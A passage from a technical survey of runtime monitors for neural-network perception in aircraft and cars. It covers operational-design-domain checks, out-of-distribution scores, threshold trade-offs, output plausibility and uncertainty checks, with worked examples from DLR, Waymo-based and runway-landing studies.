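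The check's position in the processing chain also matters. Software often brightens a dark image before passing it to the network. A brightness check after that step would pass the image, even though the detail lost in the dark is still missing. A joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), warns that normalising an image only moves the abnormality into another quantity, which may be untracked.

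### ODD conditions

Much of an ODD concerns quantities that ordinary sensors measure well. On the runway, a monitor can get the aircraft's location from GPS, its speed from wheel sensors, the time from a clock and the brightness of the scene from a light meter. It then needs only a short list of rules that compare these readings with the ODD's limits. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify such rule-based monitors.

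The difficult part is choosing quantities that represent what affects the network. The limit of 9:00 to 14:30 in He and Schumann, meant to avoid the afternoon shadow, uses clock time as a stand-in for the sun's position, but the sun is much lower at 14:30 in December than in June. A better rule would calculate the sun's height and direction from the date, time and GPS position. EASA's definition of an ODD allows for the permitted range of one parameter to depend on another in this way.

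In the landing study, the ODD includes a cone of permitted approaches. The aircraft must be between about 150 m and 5.6 km from the runway, no more than 4° to either side, and on a descent path of 2.2° to 3.8°, with limits on roll, pitch and yaw. A monitor can check all of these limits with GPS and inertial sensors. The ODD also requires clear daylight, no rain or fog, and an unobstructed view of the runway. Dario and colleagues could not check the weather or light because their images came with no record of either, so those parts of the ODD remained assumptions, as would any condition that nobody measures.

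The ODD also has to match the training data. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 (64%) of the 12,212 images in a public training set fell inside the landing cone, and they removed the rest before training. An ODD that is wider than the training data is more dangerous, because it lets the network operate in conditions for which it has no examples.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

An image can come from a working camera, inside the ODD, and still differ from everything in the training data. OOD detection is meant to recognise such images. Each image contains too many numbers for pixel-by-pixel comparison to be practical, so OOD methods reduce it to a few numbers or a single score.

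The simplest method uses general properties of the image. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) uses four: brightness, saturation (the strength of the colours), entropy (how widely the pixel values vary) and the proportion of the image that consists of edges. The method fits a curve to each property's values in the training images and rejects an image whose value lies in a part of the curve with too few examples. Dario and colleagues adopted the method, with a cut-off of, for example, 1%. If each of the four checks rejects 1% of familiar images, together they reject between 1% and 4%, depending on how much their rejections overlap.

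Cima and colleagues explain that an image is unusual if its four numbers are unusual, but it may still be unusual when they are ordinary. For example, turning a picture of a runway upside down changes none of the four.

Checking each property separately also misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes these into account:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here *z* is the list of numbers that describes image *x*, *μ* is the average of these lists over the training images, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the list has only one number, *D* is its distance from the average in standard deviations.

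Suppose brighter training images usually contain more edges, with a correlation of 0.8. One new image is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both brightness and edges. Another is 1.5 above average in brightness but 1.5 below in edges. Separate limits of two standard deviations on brightness and edges would accept both images. The Mahalanobis distance is 1.6 for the first image and 4.7 for the second, which breaks the usual pattern, as a bright but blurred image would.

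The list *z* can also consist of values from the network's hidden layers, known as features. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a method by Lee and colleagues that fits Gaussian distributions to these features and uses the Mahalanobis distance as the score. Unlike brightness and entropy, features can represent the content of an image, such as the presence of a centreline.

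A different kind of score comes from an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Engineers train it on the same images as the AI component and measure how badly it rebuilds each new one:

$$r(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i-\hat{x}_i\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of pixel values, $x_i$ an original value and $\hat{x}_i$ the rebuilt one. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.05 gives a score of 0.0025 and a typical error of 0.2 gives 0.04. An autoencoder trained on runways should rebuild a runway well and a parked lorry badly. Ferreira and colleagues consider such methods more likely than image statistics to detect unfamiliar content. However, they can miss a foggy image, which may get a low score because a smooth grey picture is easy to rebuild.

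For networks that sort images into classes, Liu and colleagues proposed an energy score, calculated from the raw outputs $f_k$ for each class *k*:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

A network might produce raw outputs of 10, 2 and 1 for one image and 3, −5 and −6 for another. Softmax depends only on the differences between an image's outputs, so it gives both images the same confidence of 99.95%. Their energies are −10 and −3, and the second image's higher energy indicates that no class fits it strongly. The energy score would not apply to TaxiNet, which has no classes, but it could apply to a network that classifies objects on a runway.

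Dario and colleagues would not use the term "OOD detection" for a score based on the network's features or outputs. An unusual value may come from an unusual image or from the network's error on an ordinary one, and the score cannot distinguish between the two causes. Computing such a score also requires running at least part of the network first, while image statistics and autoencoders need only the image.

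### Setting the threshold

To use a score as a monitor, engineers must choose the value at which it raises an alarm. They do this with held-out images, which they did not use to train the network or fit the score. Suppose they have 1,000 held-out images of normal taxiing and 200 taken in fog. The Mahalanobis distances might give the following results.

| Threshold | Normal images rejected | Foggy images rejected |
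|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| 3.2 | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| 3.7 | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

With a threshold of 3.2 and ten images a second, a 1% rejection rate means one rejection every ten seconds on average. Engineers can require several rejections in a row before the system acts, but this delays the response. They can also raise the threshold to 3.7, but the monitor then misses more than half of the foggy images. The 0.1% figure is based on a single image, so the true rate could easily be several times higher. Torens and colleagues describe the threshold as a trade-off between the performance of the AI component and how often it is available.

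The held-out images must be independent of the training images. Dario and colleagues split theirs by runway, using 22 for training and five for validation, because two images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would give an unrealistically good result. The foggy images test only fog, so a 70% detection rate on them gives no information about the rate for wet tarmac or an unfamiliar vehicle.

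### Which layer catches which input

Ferreira and colleagues classify the inputs that can mislead a network in operation. The table sets their categories against the three layers.

| Kind of input | Example | Sensor health | ODD conditions | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New class of object | A dog in front of a network that has no class for dogs | No | No | Sometimes, if the score reflects content |
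| Degraded image | Noise, blur or fog | Yes, if the camera is at fault | Yes, if a separate sensor measures the cause | Usually, if the damage is severe |
| Familiar object in unfamiliar form | An overturned truck, or a pedestrian in winter clothes when the training images show summer | No | Rarely | Sometimes, if the score reflects content |
| Deliberate manipulation | Black lines painted on a road to imitate a lane | No | No | Unreliably |
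| Familiar input that the network gets wrong | An ordinary runway crossing | No | No | No |

The right response to an alarm also depends on the category of input that raised it. A backup camera may help with a degraded image but not with an overturned truck, which will look just as unfamiliar to the network from the second camera. When an object belongs to none of the network's classes, further processing by that network can't classify it correctly, so the fallback function must not depend on a correct classification.

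Deliberate manipulation is the hardest case, because an attacker designs the input to mislead the network and may also design it to pass the monitor. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues note in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that other researchers dispute the accuracy claimed for many detectors of such attacks.

### The German Aerospace Center's air-taxi monitor

The German Aerospace Center (DLR), where Torens and colleagues work, built and flew an ODD monitor for a future air taxi. Before the aircraft lands, a neural network checks images from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site. If it finds anyone, the aircraft must not land. Missing a person is therefore the dangerous error, while a false detection causes a needless diversion.

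DLR distinguishes the conditions in which the aircraft may fly from the narrower ones in which the network may be used. The aircraft may fly at up to 100 m and 15 m/s. The network's ODD covers heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds of up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of vertical. Height matters because a person seen from 80 m fills a quarter as many pixels as from 40 m. Higher speed can blur the image, and tilting the camera changes a person's outline.

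Four sub-monitors check these limits without using the camera:

- The altitude monitor takes the GPS altitude and subtracts the height of the terrain, which it reads from a map.
- The velocity monitor uses the speed from the flight controller.
- The camera-angle monitor uses the aircraft's tilt, because the camera is fixed to the airframe.
- The geofence monitor checks that the aircraft is over the airfield, where the background is uniform, and not over trees, streets or houses.

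A separate OOD monitor calculates the four image properties. A switch accepts the network's detections only when both monitors find nothing wrong.

In October 2022, DLR flew a six-rotor drone twelve times over a test site at Cochstedt, with mannequins in place of people. The team varied the height from 10 to 80 m and the speed from 5 to 15 m/s, and on two flights tilted the camera by 45°. The flights produced 6,993 images, of which the team chose 587 at random and labelled them by hand. These 587 images contained 684 objects to detect. The team measured the network's recall (the share of these objects that it found) and precision (the share of its detections that were correct).

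| Images | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 51% | 74% |
| Inside the ODD | 87% | 96% |

The ODD clearly separates conditions in which the network works fairly well from those in which it works badly. The size of the improvement is partly due to DLR deliberately flying far outside the limits in the test. The results also do not show that the limits are in the right place. DLR based them on the available training data and engineering judgement, and planned no flight between 40 and 80 m to test whether 50 m is the right ceiling.

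Even inside the ODD, the network missed 13% of the mannequins, and the ODD monitor would have raised no alarm. Some of these misses may come from a flight on which the team covered the lens with tape, since that flight stayed within the limits for height, speed and angle. Torens and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could hover for a few seconds while the network, which processes up to 15 images a second, examines the site repeatedly. This would help with random misses, but a person who blends into the concrete in one image will probably do so in the next. The network is also outside its ODD during the last 20 m of the descent, which is below the lower height limit, so the aircraft needs some other protection against a person who walks onto the site.

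The flight with tape tested the OOD monitor. Three layers of transparent adhesive tape blurred the image, as a camera fault might. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so they were useless for detecting this fault. The edge measure was enough on its own, because it never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. The blur was severe and the background was plain, and DLR did not test milder blur or a more varied scene.

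The monitors marked the video for an operator on the ground and were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested detection but not the response. The monitored ODD also left out weather, although DLR flew only in good weather and daylight. Torens and Gupta's *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* describes follow-up work that simulates rain, snow, fog and changing daylight, because collecting flight data in these conditions is slow and expensive.

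### OOD detection from 2021 to 2026

The EASA and Daedalean study, carried out between July 2020 and May 2021, was an early attempt to fit OOD detection into an aviation safety argument. It used the example of a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. Cima and colleagues treated OOD methods as statistical tests, which provide evidence for or against a hypothesis but never a definite yes or no. They recommended first listing measurable operating parameters, including brightness, contrast and entropy, then using autoencoders to cover what the list misses. An autoencoder is less limited by what people thought to list, but its code is hard to interpret, whereas a listed parameter is easy to understand.

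The study also noted that Collins Aerospace used the technique cautiously. The company's taxiing demonstration, described earlier, included an autoencoder that checked for unfamiliar images, but Collins did not treat it as a trusted component or rely on it to enforce safety.

Five years later, the methods have improved but remain far from the error rates that aviation requires. Researchers usually test them by training a network on one collection of pictures and then mixing in pictures from others. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives results for OpenMax, an older baseline method, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, OpenMax also rejected an average of 34% of the familiar ones. The figure was 48% when the unfamiliar pictures were photographs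 of other kinds of object, and still 23% when they were handwritten digits. Newer methods do better on average, but even the paper's own method is not the best on every collection.

Part of the improvement comes from larger networks. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) calculated Mahalanobis distances from the features of general-purpose vision networks of three sizes, and detection improved with size. An aircraft has limited computing power, so it may not be able to run a monitor that needs the largest network.

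Results on standard collections may also not carry over to a specialised task. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases, where the classes look alike and conditions vary naturally. Training the network further using the energy score worked best and did not reduce its accuracy on familiar images. Some of the other methods became unstable in training at this scale, a problem Shah found largely missing from earlier publications.

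Artificial test images can also make a method look better than it is. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten algorithms that predict how well a network will perform on a new set of images, using 1,444 trained networks and 29 test sets. The algorithms worked for some kinds of change, such as artificially added damage, but not for all complex real-world changes. This task is related to OOD detection but not identical to it. Still, the results suggest caution about a runway monitor tested only with computer-generated fog.

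### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a perfect OOD detector would not be a perfect safety monitor, because a network can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues tested a network that classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When they increased the brightness in steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the images stop belonging to the training distribution. If a monitor rejects all images at the first step, it discards about four correct answers for every wrong one. If it accepts them, about a fifth of the answers it lets through are wrong.

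They then tested how much protection a perfect detector would give. They combined three familiar image collections with 27 unfamiliar sets and two types of network. They knew which collection each image came from, so they could simulate a detector that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of the experiments, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With degraded and manipulated images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

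The share of errors that an OOD detector catches in service depends heavily on how often unfamiliar images occur. The network above is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and 62.1% of the brightest ones. If half of 10,000 images are of the brightest kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 3,105 of 3,420 errors, or 91%. If only 1% are, it catches 62 of 686, or 9%. An AI component fit for aviation would make far fewer errors on familiar images, which would raise the 9% figure, but a test with an artificial mixture of images is still a poor guide to protection in service.

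A change in the mixture of images can also do harm, even when every image is familiar. The National Academies committee explains that training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones, so errors increase when rare cases become common. Suppose 5% of the training images contain long shadows. On a winter afternoon every image may contain them, but a monitor that checks one image at a time will not detect the change, because each image is familiar.

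Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches. This requires no new detection methods, because researchers can calculate the result from the same labelled images. When the team ranked six monitors by error detection, the order differed from their ranking by OOD detection. Judging monitors by the errors they catch also changes how engineers should fit them. When the team left out training images that the network had misclassified, one monitor's recall of errors rose slightly, from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

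### Errors of the monitor itself

A monitor built with machine learning also makes mistakes. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car approved to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. GPS can establish the location, but if the car uses a learned vision component to recognise fog, that component's errors can make the monitor wrong about whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD). The component is also hard to train, because engineers need examples of all the ways the car could leave the ODD.

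A deeper problem with detecting new objects is that, according to the committee, networks learn to represent only the aspects of an image that their training task requires. Suppose every runway in the training data has white markings and the network has learned only the shape of the lines. A yellow line may then produce the same features as a white one, and a Mahalanobis distance calculated from those features will be small. More varied training data reduce the problem but do not remove it. Detection is also hard to test, because engineers who collect unfamiliar images will usually want to train on them, which makes the images familiar. They can hold some back for testing, but must then assume that future surprises will resemble these.

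*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) takes the objection further. Engineers know the accuracy of OOD detectors only from tests on collections of images, the same kind of evidence that proved inadequate for the network. The detector will reduce errors, but nobody can say by how much with the precision that a very low error rate demands. The objection is sound if the safety argument depends entirely on the monitor, but weaker if the monitor removes some errors and other, better-understood protections cover the rest.

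Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues agree that a monitor is software that needs testing, but consider it easier to test than the network. The monitor outputs only yes or no, so engineers can give it deliberately altered images and check that it rejects them. These tests can show that the monitor detects the alterations the engineers tried, but not that the same alterations will occur in operation.

The most reliable remedy is to measure ODD conditions with conventional sensors wherever possible. A GPS receiver and a terrain map can establish that an aircraft is 80 m above the ground without machine learning, and a visibility sensor beside the runway can measure fog without interpreting an image. These instruments have faults too, but engineers know how to specify and test them, and fog that obscures a camera's view does not stop GPS from working. No simple instrument can detect unusual image content,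 such as a truck lying on its side, so learned OOD detection remains useful for that purpose despite its weaknesses.

Combining input checks catches more problems than using one alone. To test their later layers, Dario and colleagues added fog, blur, noise and brightness changes to 2,212 landing images and left the recorded position of the aircraft unchanged. An ODD monitor that uses only position cannot detect these changes, but an image check may. A sharp, ordinary-looking image may also come from an aircraft well outside its approach cone, which the position check detects at once. A clear image of a familiar runway, taken inside the cone, passes both checks even if the network then puts the runway in the wrong place, so detecting that error requires a check on the network's output.

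## Monitoring what comes out of the AI component

During operation, a monitor cannot compare the network's estimate with the aircraft's true position, because the true position is unknown. An aircraft that always had a reliable source of its true position would not need the network. Every output check therefore compares the estimate with a substitute, such as a fixed limit, the previous estimate or a GPS reading, and misses any error that the substitute cannot reveal.

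In tests, engineers have the correct answers, from labelled images or a simulator, and can count how many errors a check catches. Nobody can count the errors that all the checks miss once the system is in service, because the correct answers are no longer available.

| Check | What it needs | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | Limits on position and movement | Impossible values, sudden jumps | Slow drift, constant bias |
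| Consistency over time | A record of recent outputs | Flicker, oscillation, frozen values | Steady errors |
| Independent comparison | A second sensor or algorithm | Drift, bias, missed objects | Errors common to both sources |
| The network's own uncertainty | A calibrated error estimate with each output | Outputs with high stated uncertainty | Confident errors |
| Physical plausibility | Known geometry or equations of motion | Outputs that fit no real situation | Wrong outputs that fit a different real situation |
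| Learned error predictor | Labelled examples of the network's errors | Errors similar to the examples | New kinds of error |

An error's duration matters as well as its size. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, point out that industrial designers already ensure that no single failure leads directly to a hazard. One wrong estimate is therefore rarely dangerous, and the greater risk is an error that persists until something else fails too.

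### Range and rate limits

A range check rejects any value outside fixed limits. On a runway 30 m wide, an estimate that puts the aircraft 40 m from the centreline is almost certainly wrong if the aircraft was on the runway a moment ago. The check needs no second sensor, but it accepts every value between −15 m and 15 m, including a wrong estimate of 3 m when the aircraft is on the centreline.

A rate check compares successive estimates. Suppose the estimated sideways position jumps 3 m, from 0.5 m to 3.5 m, between two images taken 0.1 s apart. The aircraft would need to move sideways at 30 m/s, but it is rolling at only 5 m/s. Even if it points 30° away from the centreline, it moves sideways at 2.5 m/s, or 0.25 m between images. Engineers might add 0.35 m for random error in the estimates and reject any change greater than 0.6 m.

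The jump proves that at least one of the two estimates is wrong, but not which. If the earlier one was wrong, a monitor that keeps comparing new estimates with it will reject correct ones. Engineers can avoid this by letting the permitted change grow with the time since the last accepted estimate. At 2.5 m/s, the monitor would accept a 3 m change after about 1.1 s. It would also accept a wrong value that lasts longer than that, so it should treat a run of rejections as a fault.

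The rate check misses a slow drift. If the network's error grows at 0.2 m/s, it changes by only 0.02 m between images, one thirtieth of the limit. After 7.5 s the error has reached 1.5 m, the distance from the centreline that Boeing allowed. The estimates may not show the drift, because the controller steers to hold them steady while the aircraft moves sideways at 0.2 m/s. The monitor therefore has to compare the estimates with another position source.

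### Consistency over time

Some errors show up only in a series of outputs. An estimate that alternates between 0.25 m left and 0.25 m right of the centreline ten times a second must be wrong, because no aircraft moves that way, but the rate check accepts each 0.5 m change. Kaakai and Raffi propose a monitor that compares the present output with its limits, searches recent outputs for oscillation, and projects the current trend forward. For example, an estimate of 0.9 m that grows by 0.1 m every second will reach 1.5 m in six seconds. Their published measurements, on photographs of welds at a Renault plant, cover only input checks for brightness and blur, because the checks on past and future outputs were still in development.

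For networks that detect objects, the usual sign of trouble is flicker, in which an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive video frames. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor by Kang and colleagues that flags such objects. Another, by Chen and colleagues, learns the normal size of detected objects at each place in the picture and flags unusual sizes. Neither can flag a pedestrian whom the detector never finds, because both check only the objects in the detector's output.

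### FAME: from a written requirement to a monitor

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), a framework for generating consistency monitors from safety requirements. Engineers replace a vague requirement, such as "detect pedestrians reliably", with a rule that states distances, times and confidence values, written in a formal language for conditions that unfold over time. They then simulate rain, glare and sensor faults to find cases that violate the rule, and adjust its thresholds to reduce false alarms without missing real hazards. A code generator turns the finished rule into a small monitoring program.

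Yang and Wang tested YOLOv4, a widely used detector, in the CARLA driving simulator. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios in clear conditions and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians. Their rule covered any object that the detector classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead of the car. The detector had to report the object with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while it stayed in that area.

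The detector failed to meet the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those (93.5%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 79% and 99%. In one run, a mailbox hid up to 40% of a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames. In another, sun glare caused the detector to lose a pedestrian for twelve frames. The monitor caught this because a pedestrian already in the record had disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area.

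The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most 3.6% of runs. Yang and Wang give no false alarm figure for the difficult runs, where false alarms are probably more common.

The 31 violations were breaches of the rule, not collisions or near misses. Three frames of low confidence counted the same as a pedestrian disappearing from the output. The 93.5% therefore measures how well the monitor enforces its rule. The share of dangerous errors it would catch on a road could be quite different.

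Both misses occurred because the detector labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the rule applied only to objects labelled as pedestrians. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the specification and suggest another rule, that the detector must never label a pedestrian as a statue. Checking that rule requires the true identity of every object, which a simulator stores but a car on the road doesn't have. Engineers would need a substitute for use on the road, such as a rule that a statue may not change its position.

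### Comparison with an independent source

The slow drift on the runway becomes visible when the monitor subtracts a GPS position from the network's estimate. How soon it becomes visible depends on the accuracy of both. Suppose the network's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 m and those of GPS 0.4 m. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5\ \text{m}$$

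A threshold of three standard deviations (1.5 m) gives a false alarm on about 0.27% of comparisons, or one every 37 s at ten comparisons a second. A drift of 0.2 m/s takes 7.5 s to reach the threshold, so on average the alarm comes just as the aircraft reaches Boeing's limit.

Averaging the difference over a few seconds would allow only a slightly lower threshold, because GPS errors change slowly and averaging removes little of them. A better second source helps more. If its standard deviation is 0.1 m instead of 0.4 m, the same rule gives a threshold of 0.95 m, which the drift reaches after 4.7 s.

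A disagreement between two sources does not show which one is wrong. The system can respond cautiously in either case, or use a third source to decide between them, as the Collins Aerospace design does when it selects among several position monitors. The comparison also misses an error when a single cause makes both sources wrong in the same way.

Many vision tasks, such as telling pedestrians from vehicles, have no simple second source to check the output against, but Ferreira and colleagues find that external sensors work well when the task involves geometry. For instance, Zhou and colleagues used lidar to check a network that divides a street scene into road, vehicles and other regions, and Ramanagopal and colleagues used a second camera to find objects that a detector had missed.

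### Perception Simplex

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that uses lidar to check a car's learned obstacle detector, and brakes only for obstacles that the detector has missed and the car might hit. The team began with four fatal crashes that had public investigation reports. In three, the automated system had not detected an obstacle in its path. In the fourth, it disregarded a pedestrian after changing its classification of her. The team concluded that the monitor needs to establish only that an obstacle is there and how far away it is, and can leave classification to the network.

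The monitor uses a conventional lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar sends out beams at a series of vertical angles. Starting with the lowest, the algorithm calculates the slope between the points where neighbouring beams land. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90° at the back of a truck. The algorithm treats a change in slope of more than 10° as an obstacle. Since this is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an object must be for the core of the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. For the main lidar on Waymo's cars, the required height was below 0.5 m everywhere within the sensor's 75 m range.

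For each obstacle that the lidar algorithm finds, the monitor checks whether the learned detector has reported something in the same place. If it has, the learned driving system stays in control. If not, the monitor works out whether the obstacle could be in the car's path before the car can stop, and if so it applies the brakes. The design guarantees that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle of the required height as long as its speed stays below

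$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{(aL)^2+2aD}-aL$$

where *a* is the car's deceleration, *L* the longest computing delay and *D* the distance at which detection is certain, less a safety margin. This is the mobile robot's braking condition from earlier, solved for speed. In the team's simulation the obstacle was the back of a car, 0.75 m high. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s, the limit came to 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That corresponds to a *D* of only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m.

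Bansal and colleagues first tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings. These contained 98,224 labelled objects, of which 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the method to apply. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections, and the team inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to labels that were too large or misplaced, and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two. They concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. This is a strong result, but the same vehicles appear in successive frames, so the number of independent cases is much smaller than 7,565. The designers also judged the doubtful cases themselves.

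They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a vehicle in its path at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 m away. In a third of the runs, they removed the vehicle from the learned detector's output. Below the speed limit, these runs ended the same way as runs in which the car braked from the start, which is the best any monitor could do. Above the limit, more of them ended in collisions.

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not an oncoming car. It also depends on how clear the air is. According to typical values that Bansal and colleagues quote, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth, for example from 75 m to 7.5 m, and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, or 0.75 m. The algorithm needs the point where the lidar's lowest beam reaches the ground, which is 6.7 m away for the Waymo sensor, so it could not work at all in dense fog.

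The monitor can respond to a missed obstacle only by bringing the car to a full stop. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original design can make a car drive much less efficiently even when the learned detector has no fault, and they propose letting the two detectors exchange information.

### The network's own uncertainty

Where no second source exists, the network itself can supply an estimate of its error. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in pictures taken on the approach to landing. For each coordinate of a corner it returns an estimate *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. If *y* is the true coordinate, training minimises

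$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma$$

For an error of one pixel, the score is 10.9 if the network returns a *σ* of 0.2 pixels, 0.5 if it returns 1 and 1.6 if it returns 5. The score is lowest when *σ* matches the actual error, so training penalises both overconfidence and excessive caution.

Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles can also provide such an estimate. Monte Carlo dropout, which Ferreira and colleagues call popular because it is simple to implement, runs the network several times on the same image with different units switched off at random and measures how much the answers vary. An ensemble compares the answers of several separately trained networks. Both methods multiply the computing time, and networks trained on the same images may agree on a wrong answer.

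A stated uncertainty is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the network is right. Suppose that for each of 1,000 images, the taxiing network outputs a 90% probability that the aircraft is within 0.5 m of the network's estimate. The network is calibrated if this is true for about 900 of the images, and overconfident if it is true for only 700.

Calibration is an average over all the images, so a network can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident on a dangerous group of them. Of the 1,000 images, 950 might show ordinary stretches of runway and 50 a runway crossing. If the estimate is within 0.5 m for 893 of the ordinary images and 7 of the crossings, it is within 0.5 m for 900 images in total, which matches the reported 90% confidence exactly. But at crossings the estimate is more than 0.5 m out 86% of the time, while the network still reports 90% confidence.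 A monitor that relied on the reported confidence would accept all of these estimates.

Uncertainty estimates can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. Valentin and colleagues compare this with a weather forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day. The forecast is calibrated if it matches the yearly average, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A network that returned the same standard deviation for every image would be just as unhelpful. To be useful, the stated uncertainty must be small when the estimate is good and large when it is poor.

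Small departures from calibration matter most for the rare, large errors that a safety argument depends on. On the validation images of Valentin and colleagues, the network was slightly overconfident, and its standard deviations needed widening by about 20%. Without that correction, if the errors follow a normal distribution, about 12 in 1,000 will exceed three stated standard deviations, instead of the expected 3.

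Calibration also holds only for images like those used to measure it. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network may return a badly wrong answer with high confidence on unfamiliar images, so they add a check based on the shape of the runway instead of relying on the network's uncertainty alone.

### Physical plausibility

A plausibility check tests whether the outputs could all be true together. For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor can compare the estimated heading with the change in the estimated position. An aircraft that rolls at 5 m/s and points 4° away from the centreline moves sideways by 0.35 m each second. If the estimated position stays the same, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The check might reveal even the slow drift, which corresponds to a heading error of 2.3°, but only if the heading estimate is more accurate than that. The designers can't count on this check, because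 both estimates come from the same image.

Valentin and colleagues adapted their check from satellite navigation, where a receiver detects a faulty satellite by testing whether all its measurements agree on one position. Their system stores the surveyed positions of the runway's corners. It calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners the network has found. It then works out where the corners should appear in the picture from there, and measures the remaining differences $r_i$:

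$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

The four corners have eight image coordinates. Finding the aircraft's position and orientation uses six, which leaves two for the test. If the network's standard deviations are right, *T* exceeds 9.2 in 1% of normal images, so 9.2 can serve as the threshold. If the errors are actually 20% larger than stated, false alarms rise to about 4% of normal images.

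In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position fits both the correct near corners and the wrong far ones, so *T* was large and the check rejected the result. When the team put the same error into the predictions for all their validation images, the values of *T* were clearly separated from the normal ones. The test used one large, artificial error and images that the team had already cropped to the runway, so it does not measure how often the check would detect the errors a network would make in service.

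The check fails when the errors in the corners are correlated. If all four corners shift as they would if the aircraft were 10 m further left, they fit that false position perfectly and *T* stays small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check becomes weaker as the errors become more correlated, and cannot detect the fault at all when the correlation is complete. Extra reference points, such as painted markings, would give the test more data, though a network error that affects the whole scene may well shift those too.

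### Learned predictors of error

Engineers can also train a second model to predict when the first is likely to be wrong. This requires examples of the first model's errors, which they can collect before deployment, when they have the correct answers. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, tried this with a network that reads German speed-limit signs and is 98% accurate on undegraded pictures.

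They took 4,110 pictures and applied five levels of blur and five of haze in every combination, which produced 25 sets and 102,750 pictures. They then measured the network's accuracy on each set and assigned the set to one of three bands:

| Accuracy of the sign reader | Response of the vehicle | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Normal driving | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Reduced top speed | 7 |
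| Below 40% | Stop or hand over to a person | 3 |

A second network learned to assign single pictures to these bands. It assigned 92% of the test pictures to the right band, whereas a monitor that always output "normal driving" would be right for 60%.

The second network predicts how much blur and haze have reduced the sign reader's accuracy overall, not whether it has misread a particular sign. A set on which the reader misreads 25% of the signs still counts as normal. The 92% may also be too high. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded pictures before dividing them into training and test sets, so different versions of the same sign could end up in both. The blur and haze were artificial and uniform across each picture, and the team describes the work as an initial experiment that needs more realistic tests.

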